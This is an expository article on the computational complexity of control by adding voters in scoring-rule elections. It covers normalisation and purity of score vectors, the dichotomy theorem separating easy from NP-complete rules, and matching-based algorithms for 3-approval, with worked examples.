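# Control by Adding Voters in Scoring-Rule Elections: Which Score Vectors Make It Computationally Hard

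## Elections, scoring rules and control by adding voters

Control by adding voters is a problem in computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting and other collective decisions. The person running an election, called the chair, wants a particular candidate to win. The chair can add a limited number of extra voters and knows how each of them would vote, but cannot change anyone's opinion. Under some voting rules, the chair can quickly compute which voters to add, but under others every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the election.

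Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, cite get-out-the-vote drives as the standard example of control by adding voters. In these drives, a party targets people it believes are supporters but who might otherwise stay at home. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Weighted Electoral Control*, mention campaign managers who must decide which people to drive to the polling station when seats in the cars are limited.

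The question goes back to *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987, published in 1992). Most voting procedures are open to control in principle, and they proposed comparing procedures by how much computation control requires. They studied plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places, and Condorcet voting, which elects the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority contest, or nobody if no such candidate exists. Control by adding voters is easy under plurality and NP-complete (defined below) under Condorcet voting. A plurality ballot helps exactly one candidate, so the chair adds supporters of the favourite, up to the limit. A Condorcet ballot affects every head-to-head contest at once, and the effects of several ballots partly cancel and partly reinforce one another.

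Plurality is the simplest scoring rule. Under most others, a ballot that helps the favourite usually helps some of the favourite's rivals too, which causes a difficulty similar to the one in Condorcet elections.

### Ballots and scoring vectors

Let m be the number of candidates. A ballot ranks all m candidates from best to worst, without ties. A scoring vector is a list of numbers α1 ≥ α2 ≥ … ≥ αm, and the candidate in position i of a ballot gets αi points from it. A candidate's score is the total of these points over all ballots, and every candidate with the highest score wins.

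The familiar rules differ only in their vectors:

- Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0).
- t-approval gives one point for each of the top t positions, so plurality is 1-approval.
- t-veto gives one point for every position except the last t. With t = 1 the rule is simply veto.
- Borda uses (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0).
- Dowdall uses (1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m). Nauru elects its parliament this way.

A score vector has one entry per candidate, so a scoring rule is a family of vectors, one for each number of candidates. The results in this subject are about such families.

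The choice of score vector can determine who wins an election. The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) gives an example with twelve voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d. The table shows how often each candidate appears in each position on the ballots, and the resulting points under five rules.

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Plurality | 2-approval | Veto | Borda | Dowdall |
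|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 5.33 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 6.33 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 6.17 |
| d | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 7.17 |

Candidate d wins alone under plurality and Dowdall and ties with b for the win under Borda. Under 2-approval, all four candidates tie. Under veto, d loses to a and b because four voters rank d last, while only two rank a last and two rank b last.

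### The formal problem

An instance of control by adding voters consists of a list R of ballots from registered voters, a list U of ballots from unregistered voters (the pool), a preferred candidate p, and a whole number k, the add limit. Under the definition in Hemaspaandra and colleagues, the question is whether U contains a collection A of at most k ballots such that p is a winner when the ballots in R and A are counted together. Either list may contain the same ranking more than once.

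Unless stated otherwise, p wins if no other candidate scores higher, so a tie for first place is enough. This is the co-winner model. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick required p to finish strictly ahead of every rival, and a later section covers when that stricter requirement changes the answer.

In control by adding voters, the chair chooses which voters to add from a pool but cannot change their rankings. This differs from manipulation, or strategic voting, in which a group of voters may cast whatever rankings serve their purpose.

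The chair also knows every ranking in advance, which is rarely true in a real election. Bartholdi and colleagues deliberately gave the chair this advantage, because if choosing voters is hard even with perfect information, it will be no easier with less. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) make the same point formally in *Anyone but Him*. Complete information is a special case of any model that allows the chair's knowledge to be more or less complete, so a hardness result for the special case also holds for the general one. However, an efficient method for a fully informed chair may be of little use to one who has only opinion polls.

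A fast method for the yes/no question can also find, with little extra work, the smallest number of voters that suffices and which voters to add. To find the number, we run the method with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes. To find the voters, we keep that k and remove one ballot at a time from the pool, asking the question again after each removal. If the answer is still yes, we leave the ballot out; if it becomes no, we put it back. After one pass through the pool, the remaining ballots are a winning choice.

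### A small instance under 3-approval

Take five candidates, p, a, b, c and d, and the rule 3-approval. Only membership of the top three matters, so a set of three candidates is enough to describe a ballot. One registered voter approves {a, b, c}. The pool contains five ballots:

{p, a, b}, {p, a, c}, {p, b, c}, {p, c, d}, {p, b, d}

The add limit is k = 2.

At the start, a, b and c have one point each, while p and d have none. Every ballot in the pool gives p a point. One addition is not enough, because p would have 1 point and the added ballot would also raise at least one of a, b and c to 2. With two additions, p reaches 2 and wins exactly when no rival ends above 2, so a, b and c can each gain at most one point and d at most two.

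Suppose the chair adds {p, a, b} first. Then a and b have 2 points each and can take no more, so the second ballot must avoid both. The only such ballot in the pool is {p, c, d}. Adding it leaves p, a, b and c with 2 points each and d with 1, so p wins in a four-way tie.

Suppose instead that the chair starts with {p, b, c}. The position looks exactly as good as before, since p has 1 point, two rivals have 2 and the third has 1. But the second ballot would have to be {p, a, d} to avoid both b and c, and the pool has no such ballot. Each of the four remaining ballots raises b or c to 3. The first choice was a mistake because of which ballots remained in the pool, and the scores alone could not show this.

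Three of the ten pairs of ballots in the pool succeed: {p, a, b} with {p, c, d}, {p, a, c} with {p, b, d}, and {p, c, d} with {p, b, d}. If p had to finish strictly first, no pair would succeed, and the chair would need to add four ballots, all except {p, b, c}.

### P, NP and reductions

Ten pairs are quick to check by hand. But a chair who may choose 20 voters from a pool of 100 has about 5.4 × 10^20 possible sets of exactly 20, and a computer testing a billion sets per second would need about 17,000 years to check them all. The important question is whether a method exists that avoids checking every set.

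Complexity theory distinguishes between polynomial and exponential growth in the number of steps a method takes. A method runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size n, it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million. An exponential number of steps, such as 2^n, soon becomes too many for any computer. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some method solves in polynomial time on every instance.

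The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof may take to find. Control by adding voters under a scoring rule belongs to NP, with the collection A as the proof of a "yes". The computer checks that A has at most k ballots, adds up the points from R and A, and compares p's score with those of the rivals. In the instance above, the pair {p, a, b} and {p, c, d} is such a proof. The check requires a scoring vector that a computer can produce quickly, which all the rules listed earlier have. It also requires that winners be easy to determine, which is not true of every voting system. *Anyone but Him* mentions the system that Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876, under which deciding whether a given candidate has won appears to be harder than anything in NP.

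A polynomial-time reduction from problem X to problem Y is a procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, in polynomial time. A fast method for Y then gives a fast method for X, since one can translate an instance of X and solve the result. To show that control is hard, one must therefore reduce a problem already known to be hard to a control problem. Reducing control to a hard problem does not show this, because easy problems can also be reduced to hard ones.

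A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Reductions can be chained, so reducing one NP-complete problem to a new problem shows that the new problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. P would then equal NP, meaning that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, Computational Complexity blog post, 2026).

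Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) still describes the question as unsolved, five days after OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated proofs of a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP. Every claim that a form of control is hard therefore depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. NP-completeness also describes only the worst instances as they grow large, so it leaves open how hard a particular election is, which a later section discusses.

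### Why the number of candidates has to grow

If the number of candidates m is fixed, control under a scoring rule can be solved in polynomial time for any score vector, so it can be hard in the sense just defined only when m can grow.

Voters with the same ranking are interchangeable, so the chair only needs to decide how many to add from each group of identical ballots. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings (six for three candidates, 120 for five), and the number added from each group lies between 0 and k, so there are at most (k+1)^(m!) combinations to test. The exponent grows quickly with m but does not depend on the number of voters, so for fixed m the number of combinations is polynomial in the size of the pool.

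Under t-approval far fewer groups matter. A ballot that does not approve p cannot help p, and the order among the approved candidates is irrelevant, so the chair only needs to distinguish ballots by the t−1 rivals they approve alongside p. For 3-approval with five candidates there are six such types, and the instance above contains five of them. With 30 candidates there are 406, and trying every combination of counts is infeasible, though a cleverer method still makes 3-approval an easy rule. Bartholdi and colleagues had already remarked that when the work grows exponentially, it often does so in the number of candidates.

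The argument assumes that all voters count equally. Faliszewski and colleagues studied elections with weighted voters, such as shareholders. A voter of weight 5 counts as five ordinary voters in the scoring but as only one toward the limit on added voters. For t-approval with a fixed number of candidates, the problem remains easy because the chair should take the heaviest voters of each type first. For Borda, it becomes NP-complete with just three candidates, and the proof is a good first example of a reduction.

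The construction starts from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether positive whole numbers w1, …, wn with total 2W can be split into two groups that each sum to W. The election built from such a list has candidates p, a and b and uses the Borda vector (2, 1, 0). One registered voter of weight W ranks b first, p second and a last. The pool holds n voters with weights w1, …, wn, who all rank a first, p second and b last. The add limit is n, so the chair may add any number of them.

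Let S be the total weight of the voters the chair adds. The scores are then:

- b: 2W
- p: W + S
- a: 2S

p ties or beats b only if S is at least W, and ties or beats a only if S is at most W. So p wins exactly when the added weights sum to W, which is possible exactly when the original list has an even split. A fast method for this control problem would therefore also solve Partition.

This case is easy without weights, because all the pool voters have the same ranking and the chair can add W of them, if the pool is large enough and the limit allows it. Weights make it hard because voters with identical ballots can then have different weights, and the chair has to choose voters whose weights add up to an exact total. When every voter counts once, the problem can be hard only if there are many different ballots, which requires many candidates. The hardness proofs for unweighted elections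 therefore use more candidates as the instance they reduce from grows, so that each ballot affects only a few of many rivals.

### Other forms of control

Besides adding voters, the chair of an election may delete voters, add "spoiler" candidates who draw support from a strong rival, delete candidates, or partition the candidates or voters into groups that hold preliminary elections. Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe (2008), in *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, compare deleting voters to voter suppression and partitioning voters to gerrymandering. The difficulty of one form of control is a poor guide to the difficulty of another. Bartholdi and colleagues found plurality easy to control through its voters and hard to control through its candidates. For Condorcet voting, they found voter control hard and candidate control either easy or impossible.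 Control is constructive when the chair wants to make a candidate win. *Anyone but Him* introduced destructive control, in which the chair wants only to keep a disliked candidate from winning. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, distinguish constructive from destructive aims and shared from sole victory, and count 44 standard types of control, 24 of which involve partitions.

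## Deciding whether a given scoring rule is easy or hard to control

Control by adding voters is easy for a few scoring rules and NP-complete for every other rule in a large and natural class. Classifying a rule means writing its scores in a standard form, checking that its vectors for different numbers of candidates are consistent with each other, and comparing a few scores near the top and bottom of the ballot.

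### Normalising the vector

Different vectors can define the same rule. Suppose a contest gives 12 points for first place, 8 for last place and 10 for every place in between, so its vector is (12, 10, …, 10, 8). Subtracting 8 from every score lowers each candidate's total by 8 points per ballot, so the differences between totals, and therefore the winners, stay the same. The new vector is (4, 2, …, 2, 0). Halving its scores halves every total, which also keeps the candidates in the same order. The contest therefore always has the same winners as (2, 1, …, 1, 0), the first-last rule, which is equivalent to giving one point for first place and minus one for last.

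Suppose the middle places earn 9 points instead of 10. Subtracting 8 from (12, 9, …, 9, 8) gives (4, 1, …, 1, 0), whose entries have no common factor to divide out. Control by adding voters is NP-complete for this vector, although it is easy for (2, 1, …, 1, 0).

To normalise a score vector, first multiply all the scores by a common denominator if any are fractions. Then subtract the last score from every score. If every score is now 0, the rule is trivial and all candidates always tie. Otherwise, divide the scores by their greatest common divisor. The normalised vector ends in 0 and consists of whole numbers with no common factor.

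Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that two vectors for the same number of candidates produce the same winners in every election exactly when their normalised forms are the same. One direction follows from the arithmetic above, because multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes who wins. For the other direction, the proof gives a method for building an election in which two vectors with different normalised forms produce different winners.

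The two normalised vectors can be scaled to have the same top score T. At the first position where they then differ, one has score s and the other a smaller score s′. The election has s ballots that rank candidate a first and candidate b last, and T ballots that rank b in that position and a last. Under the vector with score s, a and b each earn s × T points from these ballots and tie. Under the other vector, a still earns s × T, but b earns only s′ × T. Extra ballots keep the other candidates out of contention by placing a and b in the top two positions, equally often in each order, and rotating the others through the positions below.

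For (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the scaled vectors are (6, 3, 0) and (6, 2, 0), which differ in second place. The method uses three ballots a > c > b and six ballots c > b > a. Adding four ballots a > b > c and four ballots b > a > c is enough to stop c from winning. With these 17 ballots, a and b tie under (2, 1, 0) with 18 points each, while c has 15. Under (3, 1, 0), a wins alone with 25 points, while b has 22 and c has 21.

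Two scoring rules are the same if their normalised vectors agree for every number of candidates, so the vector for one small number of candidates may not identify the rule. With three candidates, Borda, the first-last rule and the rule (2, 1, 0, …, 0) all have the vector (2, 1, 0), yet Borda is hard to control and the other two are easy. The difficulty depends on how the vector continues as the number of candidates grows.

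### Checking that the rule is pure

So far, nothing requires a rule's vectors for neighbouring numbers of candidates to resemble each other. A rule could use plurality when the number of candidates is odd and Borda when it is even. There are uncountably many scoring rules, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023) point out in *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation*, and for some of them no computer could produce the vectors.

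Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, introduced purity, the condition that most later work uses. A scoring rule is pure if the vector for m+1 candidates comes from the vector for m candidates by inserting one score anywhere that keeps the scores in descending order. t-approval inserts a 0 and t-veto a 1. Borda inserts m at the top, and Dowdall inserts 1/(m+1) at the bottom. A rule that switches from plurality to veto when the fourth candidate joins is not pure, because no single insertion turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 0). Pure scoring rules remain a standard class, and *The Cost of Failure* (2026) uses them for several results on campaigning in elections with fixed districts. Its definition also includes the usual requirement that each vector be computable in polynomial time.

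That requirement is needed because purity leaves a lot of freedom. In one of their proofs, Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a family of rules in which the top (m−1)/2 places earn 1 point when m is odd. When m is even, the rule may insert either a 1 or a 0, and the next insertion restores the fixed pattern. Every sequence of these choices gives a pure rule, and there are far more such sequences than computer programs, so some of these rules cannot be computed by any program.

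Without purity, rules no longer divide neatly into easy and hard. Betzler and Dorn discuss this for a related problem, and the same obstacle arises for control. If a rule has a hard vector for every odd m and an easy one for every even m, a reduction can always add one more candidate to reach an odd number. But suppose the hard vectors occur only at 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536 candidates, and so on, each number being 2 to the power of the one before. A reduction that needs 70,000 candidates would have to build an election with 2^65,536 of them, and it could not write down even one ballot in polynomial time. The usual proof of NP-completeness then fails, although there may be no known fast algorithm for the rule either.

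Purity also means that if fourth place earns more than third-from-last place for one number of candidates, it does so for every larger number, so one check is enough. This is because inserting a score into a descending list can never lower the fourth score from the top or raise the third score from the bottom.

### Fractions and flexible purity

Whether a rule counts as pure can depend on which numbers are allowed as scores. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that some pure rules with fractional scores have no equivalent pure rule with whole-number scores, even though normalising turns any single vector into whole numbers.

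The familiar Dowdall rule, for example, cannot be written as a pure rule with whole-number scores. For each m, the scores would have to be 1, 1/2, …, 1/m multiplied by some number c, possibly with a constant added to all of them. A pure rule keeps the old scores when it adds a new one. From the fourth candidate on, the new score must go at the bottom, because anywhere else it would make the ratios between the gaps wrong. The multiplier c therefore cannot change. But the gap between the last two scores is c/(m(m−1)), which is not a whole number once m(m−1) is larger than c.

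Negative scores can matter in the same way. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe a pure rule that starts from (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and then adds 4 at the top, −4 at the bottom, 8 at the top, −8 at the bottom, and so on. The bottom score falls without limit while the older scores do not change, so no pure rule with no negative scores is equivalent to it.

Normalising each vector separately can also break purity. Betzler and Dorn assumed that every vector ends in 0 and that its scores have no common factor, and they regarded this as no restriction. That is correct for a fixed m. But the pure rule (3, 2, …, 2, 0) has the vector (3, 0) for two candidates, which normalises to (1, 0), and inserting one score into (1, 0) cannot give (3, 2, 0).

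Flexible purity removes these difficulties. A rule is flexibly pure if deleting some score from the vector for m+1 candidates gives a vector equivalent, but not necessarily identical, to the one for m candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that the same rules qualify under this definition whether the scores are natural numbers, integers or fractions. These are exactly the pure rules with fractional scores.

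In practice, one can normalise the vector for each number of candidates and then check whether deleting a score from each vector gives the next shorter one after normalising again. Dowdall normalises to (4, 1, 0) for three candidates, (9, 3, 1, 0) for four and (48, 18, 8, 3, 0) for five. Deleting the last score for five candidates leaves (48, 18, 8, 3). Subtracting 3 gives (45, 15, 5, 0), and dividing by 5 gives (9, 3, 1, 0), the vector for four candidates. In the same way, (9, 3, 1) reduces to (4, 1, 0).

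### The dichotomy theorem

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the following for every pure scoring rule with rational scores whose vectors a computer can produce in polynomial time. Control by adding voters is in P if, for all but finitely many numbers of candidates, the rule is equivalent to one of these:

- t-approval with t at most 3
- t-veto with t at most 2
- (α, β, 0, …, 0) for fixed scores α ≥ β
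- the first-last rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0)

Control by adding voters is NP-complete for every other rule in the class. The form (α, β, 0, …, 0) includes plurality, 2-approval, and, when α = β = 0, the trivial rule.

The original theorem is stated in terms of equivalent rules. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, restate the list as the only easy cases once the number of candidates is large enough. Exceptions at finitely many numbers of candidates don't change whether a rule is easy or hard. Control is in P for any fixed number of candidates, so an algorithm can handle the exceptions to an easy rule separately, and the hardness proofs can always use more candidates than the exceptions to a hard rule cover.

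For example, a pure rule that is plurality for up to ten candidates, 2-approval for eleven and 3-approval from twelve on is easy to control, like 3-approval. If the rule instead adds a fourth 1 with the thirteenth candidate and only zeros after that, it becomes 4-approval, and control is NP-complete.

A result like this, which classifies every problem in a family as either in P or NP-complete, is called a dichotomy theorem. Such a theorem may not exist for every question about elections. In *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) conjecture that there is none for manipulation, or strategic voting. They expect the difficulty of manipulation under some pure scoring rules to be strictly between P and NP-complete.

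Dichotomy theorems for different problems may give different sets of easy rules. The possible winner problem asks whether a given candidate can still win once voters who have ranked only some of the candidates relative to each other complete their rankings. Betzler and Dorn proved that this problem is easy for plurality and veto and NP-complete for every other nontrivial pure rule except the first-last rule, which they could not classify. Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, then showed that it is also NP-complete for the first-last rule. So the possible winner problem is hard but control by adding voters is easy under 2-approval, 3-approval, 2-veto and the first-last rule.

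### The decision tree

The proof of the theorem divides the pure rules into cases, which can serve as a decision tree that starts from the normalised vector.

1. Check whether fourth place earns more than third-from-last place, α4 > α(m−2), for some m. If so, control is NP-complete. If not, all places from the fourth to the third-from-last earn the same score, and the vector has the form (α1, α2, α3, α4, …, α4, α5, 0). Here α4 is the repeated middle score and α5 is the score for second-to-last place.
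2. If α4 = 0, only the top three places can earn points. Control is easy if α3 = 0, which gives (α, β, 0, …, 0), or if α1 = α2 = α3, which gives 3-approval. Otherwise it is NP-complete.
3. If α4 > 0 and α2 > α4, control is NP-complete.
4. If α4 > 0 and α2 = α4, at most one top place stands out, and the vector is (α1, α4, …, α4, α5, 0). Suppose first that α5 = α4. Control is then easy if α1 = α4, which gives veto, or if α1 = 2α4, which gives the first-last rule. For any other α1 it is NP-complete.
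5. If instead α5 < α4, control is easy only when α1 = α4 and α5 = 0, which gives 2-veto. Otherwise it is NP-complete.

Fourth place can score more than third-from-last place only with seven or more candidates, because with six they are the same place. Any vector with seven or more different scores meets this condition. When the condition holds, a ballot has either at least four places that are better than most or at least three that are worse than most, and the hardness proofs in the next sections use only this fact.

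When the comparison fails for every m, each score vector contains at most six different scores, with up to three above the repeated middle score and up to two below it. Under a pure rule, a score never disappears once it has appeared, so from some number of candidates on, the rule can insert only more copies of the middle score. The other scores are then constant, so they need to be normalised only once.

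The tree compares each place's score with the score that most places earn. A higher score is a reward, and a lower score is a penalty. With only rewards, control is easy for one or two rewarded places, easy for three if the rewards are equal, and hard for four or more. With only penalties, control is easy for one penalised place, easy for two if the penalties are equal, and hard for three or more. With both, control is easy only if there is one reward and one penalty of the same size. If most places do not share a score, as under Borda, control is hard.

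A vector can be misclassified if it is not normalised first. Suppose a club gives 5 points for first place, 3 for second and 1 for every other place. The vector (5, 3, 1, …, 1) normalises to (2, 1, 0, …, 0), so control is easy, even though every place earns points. If the club instead gives 0 points for last place, the vector becomes (5, 3, 1, …, 1, 0), which has two rewards and a penalty, and control is NP-complete.

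### Examples

The table shows what decides the case for 17 rules.

| Rule | Scores | What decides the case | Control by adding voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0) | With 7 candidates, 4th place earns 3 and 5th place 2 | NP-complete |
| Dowdall | (1, 1/2, …, 1/m) | With 7 candidates, 4th place earns 1/4 and 5th place 1/5 | NP-complete |
| Formula One since 2010 | (25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | With 7 drivers, 4th place earns 12 and 5th place 10 | NP-complete |
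| 4-approval | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) | With 7 candidates, 4th place earns 1 and 5th place 0 | NP-complete |
| 3-veto | (1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0) | With 7 candidates, 4th place earns 1 and 5th place 0 | NP-complete |
| Approval of the top half | 1 for the top m/2 places, rounded down | With 8 candidates, 4th place earns 1 and 6th place 0 | NP-complete |
| 3-approval | (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) | Middle score 0, three equal rewards | Easy |
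| Two-score rule | (2, 1, 0, …, 0) | Middle score 0, third place earns 0 | Easy |
| Medal points | (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | Middle score 0, three unequal rewards | NP-complete |
| Two equal top scores and a lower third | (2, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | Middle score 0, three unequal rewards | NP-complete |
| Club rule with a penalty | (5, 3, 1, …, 1, 0) | Second place earns more than a positive middle score | NP-complete |
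| 2-veto | (1, …, 1, 0, 0) | No rewards, two equal penalties | Easy |
| Unequal penalties | (2, …, 2, 1, 0) | No rewards, two unequal penalties | NP-complete |
| One reward, two penalties | (2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0) | First place stands out, and so do the last two | NP-complete |
| Contest with 10 for the middle | (12, 10, …, 10, 8) | Normalises to (2, 1, …, 1, 0), top score twice the middle one | Easy |
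| Contest with 9 for the middle | (12, 9, …, 9, 8) | Normalises to (4, 1, …, 1, 0), top score four times the middle one | NP-complete |
| Triple top score | (3, 1, …, 1, 0) | Top score three times the middle one | NP-complete |

In Betzler and Dorn's Formula One example, each race is a ballot and each driver is a candidate. The older system, used until 2009, gave 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. It falls into the same case because fourth place earned more points than fifth. Whatever the exact amounts, control is NP-complete for any system that gives points to four or more places and nothing to the rest, as long as the number of competitors can grow. A real season has a fixed number of drivers, so the theorem does not show that controlling one would be hard.

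### Why three approvals are easy and three vetoes are hard

Control by adding voters is easy for k-approval up to k = 3 and for k-veto up to k = 2, and hard beyond those limits. Lin (2010) established both limits in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, before the general theorem, and the proofs show why they differ.

Under 3-approval, each ballot worth adding approves p and exactly two rivals. If the rivals are points and each ballot is a line joining two of them, the organiser has to choose enough lines without putting too many at any one point, which can be done efficiently. Under 4-approval, each ballot worth adding approves p and three rivals. Choosing triples is much harder than choosing pairs, and one such problem, 3-dimensional matching, is NP-complete.

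Under k-veto, the useful ballots are those that do not veto p. Every veto on such a ballot falls on a rival, so a useful ballot singles out two rivals under 2-veto and three under 3-veto. For both k-approval and k-veto, control is easy when a useful ballot singles out at most two rivals and hard when it singles out three or more. Control becomes hard at k = 4 for approval and k = 3 for veto, because a useful approval ballot uses one of its approvals on p.

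This count explains most of the remaining cases. Call a ballot useful if it gives p more points than it gives at least one rival. Under (α, β, 0, …, 0), a useful ballot ranks p first or second and singles out the rival in the other of those two places. Under (2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0), a ballot that gives p one point is useful and singles out three rivals, one at the top and two at the bottom.

Control can be hard even when each ballot singles out only two rivals, if it affects them by different amounts. Under (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), a ballot that ranks p first gives 2 points to one rival and 1 to another, and control is hard. Under (3, 1, …, 1, 0), a ballot with p in the middle moves the top rival up by two points relative to p and the bottom rival down by one, and this imbalance makes control NP-complete. Under the first-last rule, the same ballot moves the top rival up and the bottom rival down by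 one point each.

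## Solving the easy cases: approval, veto and two-score rules

When a useful ballot singles out one rival, the chair can usually choose ballots greedily, one at a time and never undoing a choice. When it singles out two, the chair needs a matching algorithm from graph theory. Hemaspaandra and colleagues credit the solutions for approval and veto to Lin's dissertation, *Solving hard problems in election systems* (2012). They added an algorithm for (α, β, 0, …, 0) that combines greedy choice with limited trial and error. A later section covers their network-flow algorithm for the first-last rule.

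All the algorithms in this section start by fixing p's final score, which determines how many points each rival can still gain without overtaking p. They then check whether enough ballots can be added without exceeding these limits.

### Greedy choice: plurality, veto and 2-approval

The greedy algorithm is simplest under plurality. The chair adds as many of p's supporters as the pool and the limit k on added voters allow, then checks whether p wins.

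Under veto, the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. The chair never adds a ballot that vetoes p, so p's number of vetoes stays the same. Each rival with fewer vetoes than p must receive enough new ones to match p's total. Suppose p has 5 vetoes, a has 3, b has 4 and c has 7. The chair then needs two ballots that veto a and one that vetoes b. Fewer than three ballots cannot work, because each ballot vetoes only one candidate. Control succeeds if the pool contains enough ballots against each rival that has fewer vetoes than p and the total needed is at most k.

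Under 2-approval, a useful ballot approves p and one rival. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Discard every pool ballot that does not approve p. Let j be the number of ballots left, or k if that is smaller.
2. Compute p's final score, which is its current score plus j.
3. Subtract each rival's current score from p's final score to get that rival's room. If any result is negative, the answer is no.
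4. For each rival, count the remaining ballots that approve it, but no more than its room. If these counts add up to at least j, the answer is yes.

Adding the largest possible number j of ballots is safe because each one gives p one point and no rival more than one, so if p wins with fewer ballots, p still wins with more. The greedy choice in step 4 is safe because each ballot uses up only one rival's room, so adding a ballot that approves a never prevents the chair from adding one that approves b.

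Suppose the registered voters give p 2 points, a 4, b 3 and c 1. The pool has two ballots for {p, a}, two for {p, b} and one for {p, c}. With k = 1, p can reach only 3 points, and a already has 4. With k = 2, p can reach 4 points, and no rival will beat p if a gains no points, b at most one and c at most three. The chair therefore adds one ballot for {p, b} and one for {p, c}. Candidates p, a and b tie with 4 points each, and p wins.

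### 3-approval as a matching problem

Under 3-approval, each useful ballot uses up some of the room of two rivals. The earlier picture of rivals as points and ballots as lines is a graph, with the points as vertices and the lines as edges. A pool ballot approving p, x and y is an edge between x and y. Several voters may approve the same three candidates, so the graph may have several edges between the same two vertices, which makes it a multigraph.

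A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex. In a b-matching, each vertex v has a capacity b(v) and can have up to b(v) chosen edges, so an ordinary matching is a b-matching in which every capacity is 1. Papers use the term b-matching differently. Huang and Pettie (2017), in *Approximate Generalized Matching*, let a b-matching use the same edge more than once, and they call the version in which each edge can be used at most once an f-factor. Lin calls that version a "simple" b-matching. Control needs the simple version because the chair cannot add the same voter twice.

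The algorithm for 3-approval is:

1. Discard every pool ballot that does not approve p. If at most k ballots remain, add them all and check whether p wins.
2. Otherwise set j = k, so that p's final score is its current score plus k.
3. Give each rival a capacity equal to p's final score minus the rival's current score. If any capacity is negative, the answer is no.
4. Find a largest b-matching. The answer is yes if it has at least j edges.

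If the b-matching has more than j edges, any j of them suffice. Each chosen edge adds one point to p and one to each of the two rivals it joins, so a set of j edges stays within the capacities exactly when no rival ends up ahead of p.

Lin's proof needs to test only the largest possible j, not every value from 0 to k, for the same reason as under 2-approval. This shortcut relies on the chair being allowed to add fewer than k voters. If the chair must add exactly k, they may have to include some who do not approve p, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed in *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* that the control problem for 3-approval is then NP-complete.

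### Finishing the five-candidate instance

In the earlier 3-approval example with k = 2, the five pool ballots become the edges ab, ac, bc, cd and bd. With j = 2, p ends with 2 points. Candidates a, b and c already have one point each, so each has capacity 1, and d has capacity 2.

The b-matchings with two edges are {ab, cd}, {ac, bd} and {cd, bd}, which match the three winning pairs of ballots found earlier.

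The bad first choice, {p, b, c}, is the edge bc, which uses all the capacity of b and c and so blocks every other edge. Unlike in 2-approval, one edge can block two others that could have been chosen together.

A matching algorithm can recover from this bad start. It looks for a route through the graph that alternates between unused and used edges and starts and ends with an unused edge. Both ends of the route must have spare capacity. Starting from the b-matching {bc}, the route a–b–c–d meets these conditions:

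- ab is unused, and a has spare capacity.
- bc is in use.
- cd is unused, and d has spare capacity.

Swapping the used and unused edges along the route removes bc and adds ab and cd. Rivals b and c each lose one edge and gain another, so they stay within their capacities, and the b-matching grows from one edge to two. A route like this is called an augmenting trail. A b-matching is largest exactly when it has no augmenting trail, so the algorithm can repeat the swap until no such trail remains.

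### Odd cycles and the cost of matching

Finding augmenting trails is fairly easy if the vertices fall into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. Graphs built from elections may not have this structure, and cycles with an odd number of edges complicate the search. These cycles can also make p lose even when there seems to be enough room for all the ballots.

Suppose p has six rivals, a to f. Two registered voters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {d, e, f}, so every rival has 2 points and p has none. The pool has six ballots, each approving p and a different pair from either {a, b, c} or {d, e, f}. Let k = 3.

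With three added ballots, p reaches 3 points, and each rival can gain at most one more point. The rivals can therefore gain 6 points in total, which is exactly what three ballots give them. But any two of the edges ab, bc and ac share a vertex, so the chair can add only one ballot from this group, and the same is true of the edges among d, e and f. The chair can add at most two ballots, so the answer is no.

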